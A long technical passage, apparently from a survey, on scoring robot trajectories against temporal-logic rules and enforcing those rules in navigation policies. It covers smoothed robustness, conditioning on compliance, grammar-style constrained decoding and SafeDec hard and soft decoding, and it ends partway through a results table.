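Donzé and Maler's version of the theorem allows such predicates because its guarantee is weaker. If the robustness is $\rho$, the verdict stays the same as long as every predicate's value changes by less than $|\rho|$. Converting this bound to a distance in metres requires a limit on how fast the predicates can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving the state by a distance $s$ changes its value by at most $Ls$. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time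 Systems*, prove that if every predicate function is Lipschitz, the robustness is too, using the largest constant among the predicates. A trajectory with robustness $\rho$ can then absorb any displacement smaller than $|\rho|/L$. Plain distance has $L = 1$. For the squared distance inside the 2 m circle, $L$ is 4, and $0.39/4$ gives 0.0975 m, just under the true value of 0.1 m.

Even with proper distances, the score may understate the margin. A robot 1 m east and 7 m north of the front door is 3 m too far west and 4 m too far north to be in the rectangular bedroom of the charging rule. "Not in the bedroom" is an "or" of four comparisons, so its score is the larger distance, 4 m, although the nearest corner is 5 m away. Fainekos and Pappas give an extreme example, "$x \geq 0$ or $x \leq 0$", which is always true but scores zero at $x = 0$. They show that the score is exact for satisfied formulas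 that combine predicates or their negations using only "and" and "always", and for violated formulas that combine them using only "or" and "eventually". Defining the distance to the whole room as a single predicate therefore removes the error at the corner.

A trajectory's margin differs from the amount of disturbance a robot can withstand. If the wheels slip by 1 cm per step in the same direction and nothing corrects the drift, a margin of 0.2 m is gone after 20 steps. A robot that steers back after each disturbance might withstand much larger ones. Das and colleagues define resilience as the largest continuing disturbance under which a system always satisfies the formula from a given starting state. They compute a lower bound on resilience from the system's equations of motion, which the robustness of a single run does not take into account.

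### One moment decides the score

Minimum and maximum each select a single value, so in the first formula above, the score of 0.2 comes entirely from the distance to the charger at step 3, and small changes at the other four steps would not affect it. A single faulty position reading can also distort the score. If the sensor had wrongly put the robot 0.4 m from the bedroom at step 2, the score would have dropped from 0.2 to −0.6.

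The score does not distinguish arriving early from arriving just before a deadline. Suppose the deadline is step 150, and one robot reaches the charger at step 40 and another at step 148. If both then stay 0.3 m from it, both score 0.2, although a delay of three steps would have made the second fail. Donzé and Maler point out the same problem with a signal that meets a deadline at the last moment and an almost identical one that misses it.

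Donzé and Maler's remedy is time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time. For a predicate that is true at step $t$, one version counts how long it has been true, and another counts how long it will remain true. If the predicate is false, the count is negative. The usual minimum and maximum rules then combine these numbers. At the deadline, the first robot has been at the charger for 110 steps and the second for 2, so their scores against delay are 110 and 2. Donzé and Maler prove that delaying every event by less than this score leaves the verdict unchanged. Requiring the robot to be closer to the charger usually shortens how long it counts as docked, so they compute a time margin for each required distance margin.

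Averaging is another remedy. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, add an operator that replaces the minimum over a window with a weighted sum,

$$\rho(\mathcal{I}^{M}_{[a,b]}\,\phi,\ t) = \sum_{\tau = t+a}^{t+b} M(\tau)\,\rho(\phi, \tau),$$

where $M(\tau)$ is the weight of step $\tau$. Every step now contributes, but the result no longer means "always". With equal weights of 1/5, the *Clear* margins in the example average 0.92. If the margin at step 3 had been −0.3 instead of 0.3, the average would still have been 0.80, even though the robot had come too close to the bedroom. A developer can use a plain average to compare two runs that both comply, after checking compliance with the ordinary score.

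### Comparing metres with degrees

All the margins so far have been in metres. Docking may also require the robot to face the charger to within 10°. Suppose the robot stops 0.8 m away, facing 18° off. Its margins are −0.3 m and −8°, so its score, the minimum, is −8. A program that optimizes this score will correct only the heading until the heading error is down to about 10.3°. If the programmer had used radians, the heading margin would have been −0.14 and the program would have corrected the distance first, even though the robot's task is the same.

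Changing a predicate's units or dividing its margin by a positive constant does not change the margin's sign, so developers can choose a scale for each predicate without changing which runs comply. A simple choice is to divide by the threshold. Missing a 0.5 m threshold by 0.3 m then gives −0.6, and missing a 10° threshold by 8° gives −0.8. This method cannot be used when the threshold is zero, and the resulting score has no clear physical meaning.

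Dividing each margin by its typical error usually makes the score more informative. Suppose the robot's position estimate is accurate to within 5 cm and its heading estimate to within 2°. A run with margins of 0.2 m and 4° then scores $\min(4, 2) = 2$. By Donzé and Maler's theorem, the run would still satisfy the formula if both quantities were off at once, each by less than twice its typical error. Without the scaling, the score would be 0.2, and the theorem would cover changes of up to 0.2 m and 0.2°, a needlessly tight limit on the heading.

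### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

Some methods use the score to improve a trajectory as well as to judge it. They need the score's gradient, which is how much the score would change if the position at each step moved slightly. They use it to steer the generation of a motion or to train a policy. For an exact maximum, the gradient is 1 at the step with the largest value and 0 at all the others. Leung and colleagues warn that nesting minimums and maximums leaves many zeros in the gradient, so it gives no guidance for most of the trajectory.

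The usual solution is to replace the maximum with a weighted average that favours large values:

$$\widetilde{\max}_\beta(x) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j}}, \qquad \widetilde{\min}_\beta(x) = -\widetilde{\max}_\beta(-x).$$

The weights come from the softmax function, which also turns a navigation model's logits into probabilities. The weighted average equals the plain average when the sharpness $\beta$ is 0 and approaches the true maximum as $\beta$ grows. The table applies it to $F_{[0,4]}(\text{Charger})$ in the example, whose exact score is 0.2. The last three columns give the gradient, which is the change in the score per metre of extra *Charger* margin at that step.

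| Sharpness $\beta$ | Smoothed score | Gradient, step 2 | Gradient, step 3 | Gradient, step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 1.09 | −0.02 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Low sharpness spreads the gradient over several steps but makes the score inaccurate. At $\beta = 1$, the score is negative even though the robot reached the charger. At $\beta = 30$, which Torshizi and colleagues use in their controller, the score is accurate to four decimal places, but the gradient is again almost entirely at step 3. Leung and colleagues recommend raising $\beta$ gradually during the optimisation, so that the gradient covers several steps early on and the score is accurate later.

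The negative entries at $\beta = 5$ are a side effect of the averaging. Moving the robot closer to the charger at step 2 gives that step more weight, and since its margin is still poor, the average drops. A common alternative avoids this:

$$\widetilde{\max}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_i e^{\beta x_i}.$$

The gradient of this log-sum-exp formula is never negative. However, the formula always overestimates the maximum of two or more values, which a weighted average never does. At $\beta = 5$, log-sum-exp gives 0.25 for the same run.

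These biases determine which errors to expect. With the weighted average, "eventually" can look violated when it is satisfied, which is a false alarm, and "always" can look satisfied when it is violated, which is worse. Suppose the *Clear* margins had been 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.5. The exact score is −0.1, but the smoothed minimum is 0.43 at $\beta = 1$ and −0.05 at $\beta = 5$. Log-sum-exp has the opposite biases, so it can produce false successes for "eventually" and false alarms for "always".

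If a program uses the weighted average for every maximum and log-sum-exp for every minimum, and "not" appears in the formula only directly in front of predicates, the smoothed score is never higher than the exact score. A positive smoothed score therefore proves that the trajectory complies, but a trajectory with a negative one may or may not comply.

In general, either formula is off by at most $\log(n)/\beta$ for $n$ values, and in nested formulas the errors add up. The charging rule contains an "and" of two parts, an "eventually" over 151 steps and an "always" over 11 steps. At $\beta = 30$ per metre, the error is therefore at most $(\log 2 + \log 151 + \log 11)/30$, or about 0.27 m. If a smoothed score is further from zero than this, its sign is correct. The limit is a worst case, but it is not negligible, because a docking margin cannot exceed 0.5 m. Scaling the margins also changes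 the $\beta$ needed. Dividing them by 5 cm makes their values 20 times larger, so $\beta = 1.5$ then has the same effect as $\beta = 30$ per metre did before.

The simplest safeguard is to optimise with the smoothed score, then use the exact score to decide whether the finished trajectory satisfies the formula. The exact score takes little computation and needs no gradient.

### Scoring an unfinished run

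While a robot is still moving, its trajectory is incomplete, but a program can calculate the lowest and highest scores the run could still end with. It gives each future predicate margin a range of possible values, then applies the operator rules once to the lower ends and once to the upper ends. "Not" swaps the two ends and flips their signs.

In the example, the *Charger* margin can never exceed 0.5 (at the charger itself) and the *Clear* margin can never fall below −1.0 (at the bedroom's edge or inside, if the distance counts as zero there). For "reach the charger and keep clear", the bounds develop as follows:

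| Last recorded step | "Reach the charger" | "Keep clear" | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.4 to 0.5 | −1.0 to 0.6 | −1.0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | −1.0 to 0.3 | −1.0 to 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A lower bound above zero means the run will comply whatever happens next, and an upper bound below zero means a violation has happened or can no longer be avoided. At step 3 the robot has reached the charger, so the lower bound for that part of the formula becomes positive. The formula as a whole remains undecided because the robot could still approach the bedroom.

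The bounds are more informative when the ranges are narrower. If the program assumes that the robot could be anywhere at the next step, the upper bound stays positive until the deadline passes, even when the robot is going to miss it. With a speed limit, the upper bound can turn negative sooner. At 0.2 m per step, a robot 10 m from the charger at step 110 can get no closer than 2 m by step 150, so the upper bound at step 110 is already $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$.

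Some software gives an unfinished run a single score, which depends on an assumption about the missing steps. In SafeDec, Kapoor and colleagues score the recorded run plus one predicted step as if the run ended there. For "always avoid", this score is the upper bound, so a negative score can't become positive later. For a deadline, the same calculation would give a negative score at every step until the robot arrived, even if it had plenty of time. The program by Leung and colleagues fills the missing steps with the last value by default. After step 3 of the example, this would give "reach the charger and stay one more step" a score of 0.2, as though the robot would stay where it was, but the final score was −0.1. Bounds would have given a range of −0.4 to 0.2 after step 3, which correctly leaves open whether the run will satisfy the formula.

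### STLCG++ and GradSTL

STLCG, a program by Leung and colleagues, turns a formula into a network of small operations that the machine-learning library PyTorch can differentiate automatically. It processes the run backwards, one step at a time, and keeps the values it still needs in memory. This is slow for long runs because each step needs the result of the step processed before it.

*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) replaced the loop with a single operation on a grid. To evaluate "eventually" from every starting step, the program copies the margins into a column for each start, masks the entries outside the time window, and takes the maximum of every column at once. For "always" it takes the minimum. Graphics processors (GPUs) handle this kind of parallel work well. In tests with six formulas and runs of up to 512 steps, STLCG++ on a GPU cut computing time relative to STLCG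 by about 95% in the JAX library and 85% in PyTorch.

The grid also corrects an error in smoothed scores. STLCG reapplies the weighted average at each step of its loop, so the values that enter first get averaged many times. For $F_{[0,4]}(\text{Charger})$ at $\beta = 5$, a loop running backwards from step 4 gives 0.105, while a single average over all five margins gives 0.120. The distortion can grow with the length of the run. Log-sum-exp does not have this problem, because applying it in stages gives the same result as applying it once.

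STLCG++ can also calculate how the score would change if a time window started or ended slightly earlier or later. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues used this to recover a rule's time window from noisy recordings. The grid takes up a lot of memory, since "until" needs a three-dimensional grid whose size grows with the cube of the run's length. On an ordinary processor with JAX, "until" also took about nine times as long as with the old loop. Like its predecessor, STLCG++ requires equal time steps, and the user has to choose the value that fills in for missing steps. In one published example, the signal's last value is 7 and the entire window lies after the signal ends. The score is 7 if the program repeats the last value and −100,000 if the user has chosen that number as the filler.

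GradSTL (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) is designed to be correct and to work with irregularly sampled recordings. Chevallier and colleagues defined STL, its smoothed robustness and the gradient in Isabelle, a proof checker. They proved that the score is sound and the gradient is correct, and Isabelle generated code from the verified definitions. PyTorch can call this code like any other function. To handle unequal gaps between samples, GradSTL subtracts the elapsed time from the window as it moves along the run. For example, a window of 5 to 10 seconds becomes 3 to 8 seconds after a gap of 2 seconds. GradSTL evaluates the inner formula whenever the window contains zero.

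In one case study, a simulated medical robot has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bed and return to its dock. It must spend 5 seconds each at the cabinet and the bed, avoid the furniture and keep to a speed limit. The initial path passed through obstacles. After 500 rounds of gradient-based adjustment on 50 unevenly spaced samples, the path satisfied the whole formula.

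GradSTL's soundness proof covers the score only as the smoothing shrinks to zero, so a score with noticeable smoothing can still have the wrong sign. The size of the score also differs from ordinary robustness, because the published definition puts time offsets and predicate margins into the same minimum and maximum. An example is "always clear" with a window that starts immediately, one sample per second and no smoothing. If the only violation is a margin of −2.0 at the second sample, ordinary robustness is −2.0, but GradSTL's definition gives −1 because one second has elapsed. If the only violation is at the first sample, GradSTL's definition gives 0. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which covers only positive and negative scores. Reading the score as a distance in metres requires recomputing it with the ordinary rules.

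In GradSTL's version of "until", $\phi_1$ only has to hold from the start of the window. A robot could therefore dock at step 5, leave before step 10 and still satisfy $(\neg\text{Charger})\,U_{[10,150]}(\text{Stove})$. Yüksel and Aksaray's definition forbids this because it requires $\phi_1$ to hold from the current step. The two definitions agree when the window starts at 0.

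## Deciding what the constrained policy should be

A robot can satisfy the charging rule by driving straight to the charger and staying there until the run ends, but then it will never find an alarm clock. A formula only separates runs that comply from runs that don't, so a developer has to decide how the robot should behave while complying before choosing a method to enforce the rule. The usual answer is that it should behave as much like the base policy as the formula allows.

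### Conditioning on the formula

Over a whole run, the base policy produces a sequence of actions $a = (a_0, \dots, a_{T-1})$. The probability of the sequence, $p(a)$, is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Kapoor and colleagues define the ideal as this distribution conditioned on the formula $\phi$:

$$p^*(a) = \frac{p(a)\,\mathbf{1}[a \models \phi]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} p(a')\,\mathbf{1}[a' \models \phi].$$

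The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a \models \phi]$ is 1 if the resulting trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so $Z$ is the probability that a sequence sampled from the base policy complies. Conditioning gives violating sequences probability zero and preserves the relative odds of compliant ones. If the base policy searches the bathroom three times as often as the kitchen, and both searches comply, the conditioned policy keeps that ratio.

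The definition assumes that the actions determine the trajectory, as they do in a static house with wheels that never slip. Otherwise, conditioning also changes the odds of events outside the robot's control. Suppose the base policy takes a shortcut in half its runs and a longer route in the rest. The longer route always complies, while the shortcut complies only if a door is open, which it is half the time. A third of the compliant runs then use the shortcut, always with the door open. But a robot that takes the shortcut in a third of its runs will find the door shut in half of those, so it will break the rule in one run out of six.

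Conditioning on the constraint alone also doesn't account for task success. Suppose the base policy finds the bedroom clock in 70% of its runs, finds the bathroom clock in 10%, and wanders without finding either in 20%. With the bedroom off limits, only the last two kinds of run remain, and the success rate drops from 80% to 33%. A policy that always went to the bathroom would comply and succeed every time. Conditioning on task success as well would produce that policy, but it requires a program that can predict success.

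### Why this is the smallest change

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let $q$ be any distribution that gives violating sequences zero probability. For every compliant sequence, $p(a) = Z\,p^*(a)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{Z\,p^*(a)} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*) - \log Z.$$

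The term $-\log Z$ is the same for every $q$, and $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$ reaches its minimum of zero when $q = p^*$. The conditioned distribution is therefore the compliant distribution closest to the base policy, and its divergence from the base policy is $-\log Z$.

A rule that the base policy usually satisfies requires only a small change to the policy. In Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, unconstrained SPOC stayed out of the forbidden regions in 72% of runs. If the probability were 72% in every house, the divergence would be $-\log 0.72$, or about 0.33. For a rule that it satisfied only 1% of the time, the divergence would be 4.6.

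The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. If the base policy $p$ has any chance of breaking the rule, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is infinite for every compliant policy $q$, so it cannot be used to rank them.

### A soft version

Exact conditioning treats a run that clears the bedroom by a centimetre the same as one that clears it by a metre. The soft alternative reweights each sequence by its robustness $\rho(a)$:

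$$q_\lambda(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{\lambda \rho(a)}}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,e^{\lambda \rho(a')}}.$$

For positive $\lambda$, similar algebra shows that $q_\lambda$ maximises the average robustness minus $\frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. So $\lambda$ sets how much extra divergence from the base policy is acceptable for each extra metre of margin. The table shows this trade-off for an invented choice between three routes.

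| Route | Robustness (m) | Base policy | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 20$ | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bedroom | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Close to the bedroom | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Around the bedroom | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

At $\lambda = 5$, the robot still has a 4% chance of driving through the bedroom, and no finite $\lambda$ eliminates that chance. Raising $\lambda$ also concentrates the probability on the route with the widest margin, even though the base policy takes the other compliant route three times as often. Exact conditioning would preserve that preference, but raising $\lambda$ approaches it only if the score is 1 for every compliant run and 0 for every other run. The right $\lambda$, like the sharpness $\beta$ of a smoothed score, depends on the units of the margins.

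A developer can combine the two versions. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the base probability by any set of non-negative scores, which can include yes-or-no checks. Multiplying by both $\mathbf{1}[a \models \phi]$ and $e^{\lambda\rho(a)}$ rules out violations and favours wider margins among the remaining runs.

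### Why acting step by step misses the target

A navigation policy chooses one action at a time, so software has to turn the target into probabilities for the next action. Suppose the robot can go down the hallway past the bedroom (A) or through the kitchen (B), and the action after that determines whether it complies. The base policy chooses A with probability 0.9. After A, it violates the constraint by turning into the bedroom with probability 0.9. After B, it complies with probability 0.9.

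| First action | Base policy | Chance of complying afterwards | Product | Removing only dead ends | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hallway) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B (kitchen) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Many constraint methods remove only dead ends, meaning actions after which the robot can no longer comply. Neither A nor B is a dead end, so A keeps its probability of 0.9. At the next step, the software blocks the turn into the bedroom. Every run complies, but 90% of them start with A, after which the base policy would almost always make that turn. Exact conditioning gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, because equally many of the base policy's compliant runs start with each action.

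The divergence from the base policy is 2.08 for the method that removes dead ends and $-\log 0.18$, or 1.71, for exact conditioning. Making the smallest change at each step therefore does not minimize the change to the whole run.

The exact rule for a single step is

$$p^*(a_t \mid h_t) = p(a_t \mid h_t)\,\frac{S(h_t, a_t)}{S(h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far and $S$ is the probability that the base policy, continuing without constraints, will satisfy the formula. For A, this gives $0.9 \times 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.5$. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, call $S$ the survival probability and prove the rule for language models. They also show that removing dead ends gives the exact probabilities at a step only when all the remaining actions have the same survival probability.

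### How language-model researchers correct the bias

The same problem arises when software forces a language model to write in a formal grammar, such as a programming language's. At each step, the software removes every token (a word or piece of a word) after which no valid text is possible. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed how much this can distort the output. They asked the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without a grammar. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the software then forced it to write 00000.

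Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for sampling from the exact conditional distribution. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts by removing only dead ends. After each sample, it records how much probability the removed tokens had and lowers its estimates of the survival probabilities accordingly. The estimates converge to the true values, but sometimes very slowly. On one programming problem, ASAp gave 1,588 correct answers in 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for the standard method. On another, where it converged slowly, ASAp gave 69 correct answers, compared with 363 for the standard method.

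Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the bias by generating several drafts, called particles, at the same time. Loula and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Extend every particle by one token, choosing only from the allowed tokens.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the share of the model's probability that the allowed tokens had.
3. Resample, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low weights.

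In the robot example, nine of ten particles would typically take A and one would take B. At the second step, the allowed actions have a total probability of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The nine A particles therefore have a combined weight of 0.9, as does the single B particle, which restores the exact 50-50 split. However, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten particles takes B, and reweighting cannot recover an option that no particle has taken. *Grammar Control* describes this kind of weighted estimate as consistent but biased, meaning it converges to the correct value as the number of particles grows but can be off on average for any fixed number.

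That paper, *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), applies the method to small language models. Loula and colleagues tested reweighting on database queries, using ten particles. Accuracy was 55.9% when the software only removed dead ends and 59.7% when it also reweighted. In a test on formalising goals, reweighting made no significant difference, so the bias matters more for some tasks than for others.

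A faster option is to learn the survival probabilities in advance. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, drew 1,000 unconstrained texts per grammar and trained a small model to predict whether a text would turn out valid, given the next token and the state of the grammar-checking software. Adding the logarithm of the prediction to each allowed token's logit cut the divergence from the exact target by a factor of four to five on average. The simpler of their two main versions took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 16.6 for ASAp. A robot version could predict compliance from the robot's position, the time left and the parts of the formula already satisfied.

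A language model can continue a draft from the text alone, but a robot policy needs a new camera image after every action. Simulating ten possible futures therefore requires software that predicts images, and a dynamics model that tracks only position and heading is not enough. Image prediction is unnecessary within a single action chunk, because the policy generates the whole chunk from one observation.

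### Rejection sampling and best-of-N

Rejection sampling draws complete sequences from the base policy until one complies. It samples exactly from the target distribution, because compliant sequences keep their relative probabilities. If the base policy complies with probability $p$, the method needs $1/p$ tries on average, which is about 1.4 at 72%, 5.6 in the two-step example and 100 at 1%. The draws must happen in a simulator or a dynamics model, because a physical robot cannot undo entering the bedroom.

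*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of tries without losing exactness. Its algorithm, CARS, checks each draft for every token that would have made it invalid, including tokens the model did not choose, and excludes them from later drafts. CARS needed 183 samples on average to obtain 100 valid molecules, compared with 793 for plain rejection sampling. It works poorly when violations show up late, because each failed draft then rules out very little. Deadline formulas cause this problem if the software waits for the deadline to pass before it rejects a run.

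Best-of-N selection draws a fixed number of candidates, $N$, and keeps the one with the highest robustness. If each candidate complies with probability $p$, independently of the others, at least one complies with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$. For $N = 10$, this is 86% at $p = 0.18$ but only 10% at $p = 0.01$. Reaching 95% at $p = 0.01$ would take 299 candidates. The developer also has to decide what the robot should do when no candidate complies, such as stopping or handing over to a backup policy.

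Best-of-N chooses the candidate with the highest score, which favours wide margins, so it behaves more like the soft target than like exact conditioning. If no two candidates tie, the divergence of best-of-N from the base policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.40 for ten candidates. Keeping the first compliant candidate instead gives the exact target whenever at least one candidate complies.

### When the base policy almost never complies

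Yüksel and Aksaray checked unconstrained runs against their three-region rule, which also put two other regions off limits. SPOC, PoliFormer and FLaRe each ran 200 times, looking for a laptop, and no run satisfied the rule. Zero successes in 200 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so rejection sampling would need at least 67 tries on average. The true rate could be far lower, since looking for a laptop doesn't require touring the house.

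The probability can become very small under the charging rule. Suppose that at each step at the charger, the base policy gives a 5% probability to actions that keep the robot there. Staying for 10 steps then has a probability of $0.05^{10}$, or about $10^{-13}$, and rejection sampling would take about ten trillion tries. Sequential Monte Carlo has the same problem if it draws its particles from that policy. Loula and colleagues note that the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between the target distribution and the one that generates the particles.

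Even a perfect sampler might give poor results here. Softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so the exact target exists, but it consists of runs in which the base policy docked by accident. The base policy's training had little effect on the relative probabilities of these very unlikely runs, so staying close to that policy no longer ensures sensible behaviour.

One remedy is to make compliance more likely before enforcing it. If adding the rule to the instruction raised the chance of complying from 0.1% to 10%, the average number of tries needed would fall from 1,000 to 10, although without enforcement the policy would still break the rule 90% of the time. The target would then be the policy given the new instruction, conditioned on compliance.

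Another remedy is to get the compliant behaviour from a backup policy. Yüksel and Aksaray keep every action after which such a policy could still satisfy the formula, no matter how unlikely the base policy is to satisfy it. In the two-step example, this would leave A at 0.9. The method no longer matches the exact target, but its test still works when the base policy never complies.

### What the developer can access

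The choice of method depends largely on which parts of the model a developer can read or change. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that removing tokens requires the model's probabilities at every step, which OpenAI's service did not provide at the time. The same limitation applies to any robot model that returns only finished actions.

| Access | What the developer can do |
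|---|---|
| Logits | Rule out an action, or add the logarithm of its estimated survival probability |
| Denoising steps | Push the unfinished action chunk towards higher robustness |
| Weights | Train the policy to comply, with a penalty for moving away from the original |
| Finished actions only | Draw several candidates and select one, or replace an action before the robot executes it |

If a policy is trained with robustness as the reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy is the soft target $q_\lambda$ with $\lambda = 1/\beta$, provided that the actions determine the trajectory. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a language model's weights with the grammar applied and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to a frozen copy of the original.

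A developer using FLaRe, SPOC or PoliFormer can edit the logits directly. With π0.5, the options are to intervene in the denoising steps, retrain the weights or select among finished action chunks.

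## Blocking or discouraging actions one step at a time

SafeDec edits a navigation policy's logits just before the robot samples its next action. Kapoor and colleagues first posted the method in September 2025, in *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025), and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The idea comes from the software that makes a language model follow a grammar by removing tokens. A grammar checker only has to read text, but a rule about rooms concerns where the robot will be, so SafeDec first has to predict what each action would do. At every step, the software does four things:

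1. It reads the policy's logit for each action.
2. It predicts the next state for each action with a dynamics model.
3. It computes the formula's robustness on the recorded run plus that one predicted state, using STLCG++.
4. It changes the logits according to the scores, applies softmax and samples an action.

The dynamics model is the simple position-and-heading model of the household robot, known as a unicycle model. With floor coordinates $x$ and $z$ and heading $\theta$, a forward move of length $d$ gives

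$$(x,\, z,\, \theta) \;\to\; (x + d\cos\theta,\; z + d\sin\theta,\; \theta),$$

and a turn changes only $\theta$. Checking the formula takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second per step. The policy's weights stay the same, so a developer can write a new rule for every run, but the robot must always know its position on the map.

### Hard decoding

Hard decoding sets the logit of every violating action to minus infinity:

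$$\tilde z_i = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if the predicted state violates the formula} \\ z_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Softmax then gives those actions a probability of zero, and the remaining actions keep their relative odds. Suppose a forbidden region begins 0.1 m in front of the robot. The base policy would move forward with probability 0.70, turn left with 0.20, turn right with 0.05 and back up with 0.05. After the software blocks the forward move, the robot turns left with probability 0.67, turns right with 0.17 and backs up with 0.17.

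Kapoor and colleagues compare this with a filter that lets the policy sample an action, then replaces the action with a turn on the spot if it would break the rule. The filter follows the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller that has been proven safe takes over when a more capable one is about to do something dangerous. In the example, a filter that defaults to a right turn would turn the robot right 75% of the time, even though the policy is four times as likely to choose left as right.

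The replacement can also affect later decisions. The model in *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) takes its own previous action as an input at the next step. After the filter intervenes, that input is either an action the model did not sample or one the robot did not execute. Hard decoding avoids this because the robot always executes the action the model sampled, though the model may have given that action a low probability.

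Hard decoding differs from exact conditioning on the formula because it does not lower the probability of an allowed action that usually leads to a violation later.

### Soft decoding

Soft decoding leaves every action possible and raises the logits of those with better scores:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \beta\, e^{\alpha \rho_i}.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the robustness for action $i$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the adjustment depends on $\rho_i$. In the example, turning leaves the robot 0.1 m outside the region ($\rho = 0.1$) and moving forward puts it 0.1 m inside ($\rho = -0.1$). With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, turning gains $10\,(e^{0.1} - e^{-0.1})$, or about 2.0, relative to moving forward. This multiplies the odds of turning rather than moving forward by $e^{2.0}$, about 7.4.

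Whether that is enough depends on how much probability the policy gives to going in. The table assumes a policy that would choose the violating move with probability 0.9 and a compliant move with probability 0.1.

| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds shift | Chance of the violating move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 88% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 77% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 55% |
| 15 | 20 | 31% |
| 20 | 55 | 14% |

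Kapoor and colleagues argue that keeping every action available helps when the dynamics model is slightly wrong, because an action that looks unsafe may be safe in reality. This is true of a doorway the robot can just fit through, but keeping every action available also lets the robot enter a forbidden room when the model correctly predicts that it will.

Near the boundary, $e^{\alpha\rho}$ is roughly $1 + \alpha\rho$, so the rule behaves like a single-step version of the soft target, with $\lambda = \alpha\beta$. Further away, the exponential grows rapidly. If the robot has never been closer than 2.1 m to the region and considers a move that would bring it to 1.9 m, the same settings shift the odds against that move by a factor of about 2.7 million. The rule would then discourage a harmless approach far more strongly than actual entry. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this effect, and so does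 applying the rule only when needed. On their ICML slides, Kapoor and colleagues reweight the actions only after predicting a violation.

Using the whole run as the signal creates another weakness, because the score of an "always" formula is the minimum over all steps so far. Suppose the robot once passed within 0.05 m of the region and is now 0.8 m away. Moving forward would bring it to 0.6 m and backing up would take it to 1.0 m, but both actions score 0.05, as does every turn. Soft decoding then adds the same amount to each logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged until some action would bring the robot closer than 0.05 m.

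The ties matter more after a violation. If the robot has been 0.3 m inside the region, leaving and staying at that depth both score −0.3, so the rule does not favor leaving. Scoring only the predicted state would remove these ties, and Kapoor and colleagues' equation for the soft rule can be read that way. Yüksel and Aksaray, however, describe SafeDec as scoring the executed trajectory together with the prediction. The predicted state is enough for avoidance and geofence rules, but ordering and no-return rules need the history, because whether a room is forbidden depends on where the robot has already been.

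### Results with three navigation policies

Kapoor and colleagues tested SPOC, FLaRe and PoliFormer in homes generated for AI2-THOR, a photorealistic household simulator, with 200 episodes per setting. The four formulas were avoidance, geofence, ordering and no return. For avoidance, they placed forbidden regions of 1 m² at random. For the geofence, they required the robot to stay inside a random selection of each house's rooms. Each cell below gives the STL satisfaction rate, then the task success rate, as percentages.

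| Rule and policy | Unconstrained | Filter | Hard decoding | Soft decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, SPOC | 72.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 76.0 |
| Avoidance, FLaRe | 75.5 / 82.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 |
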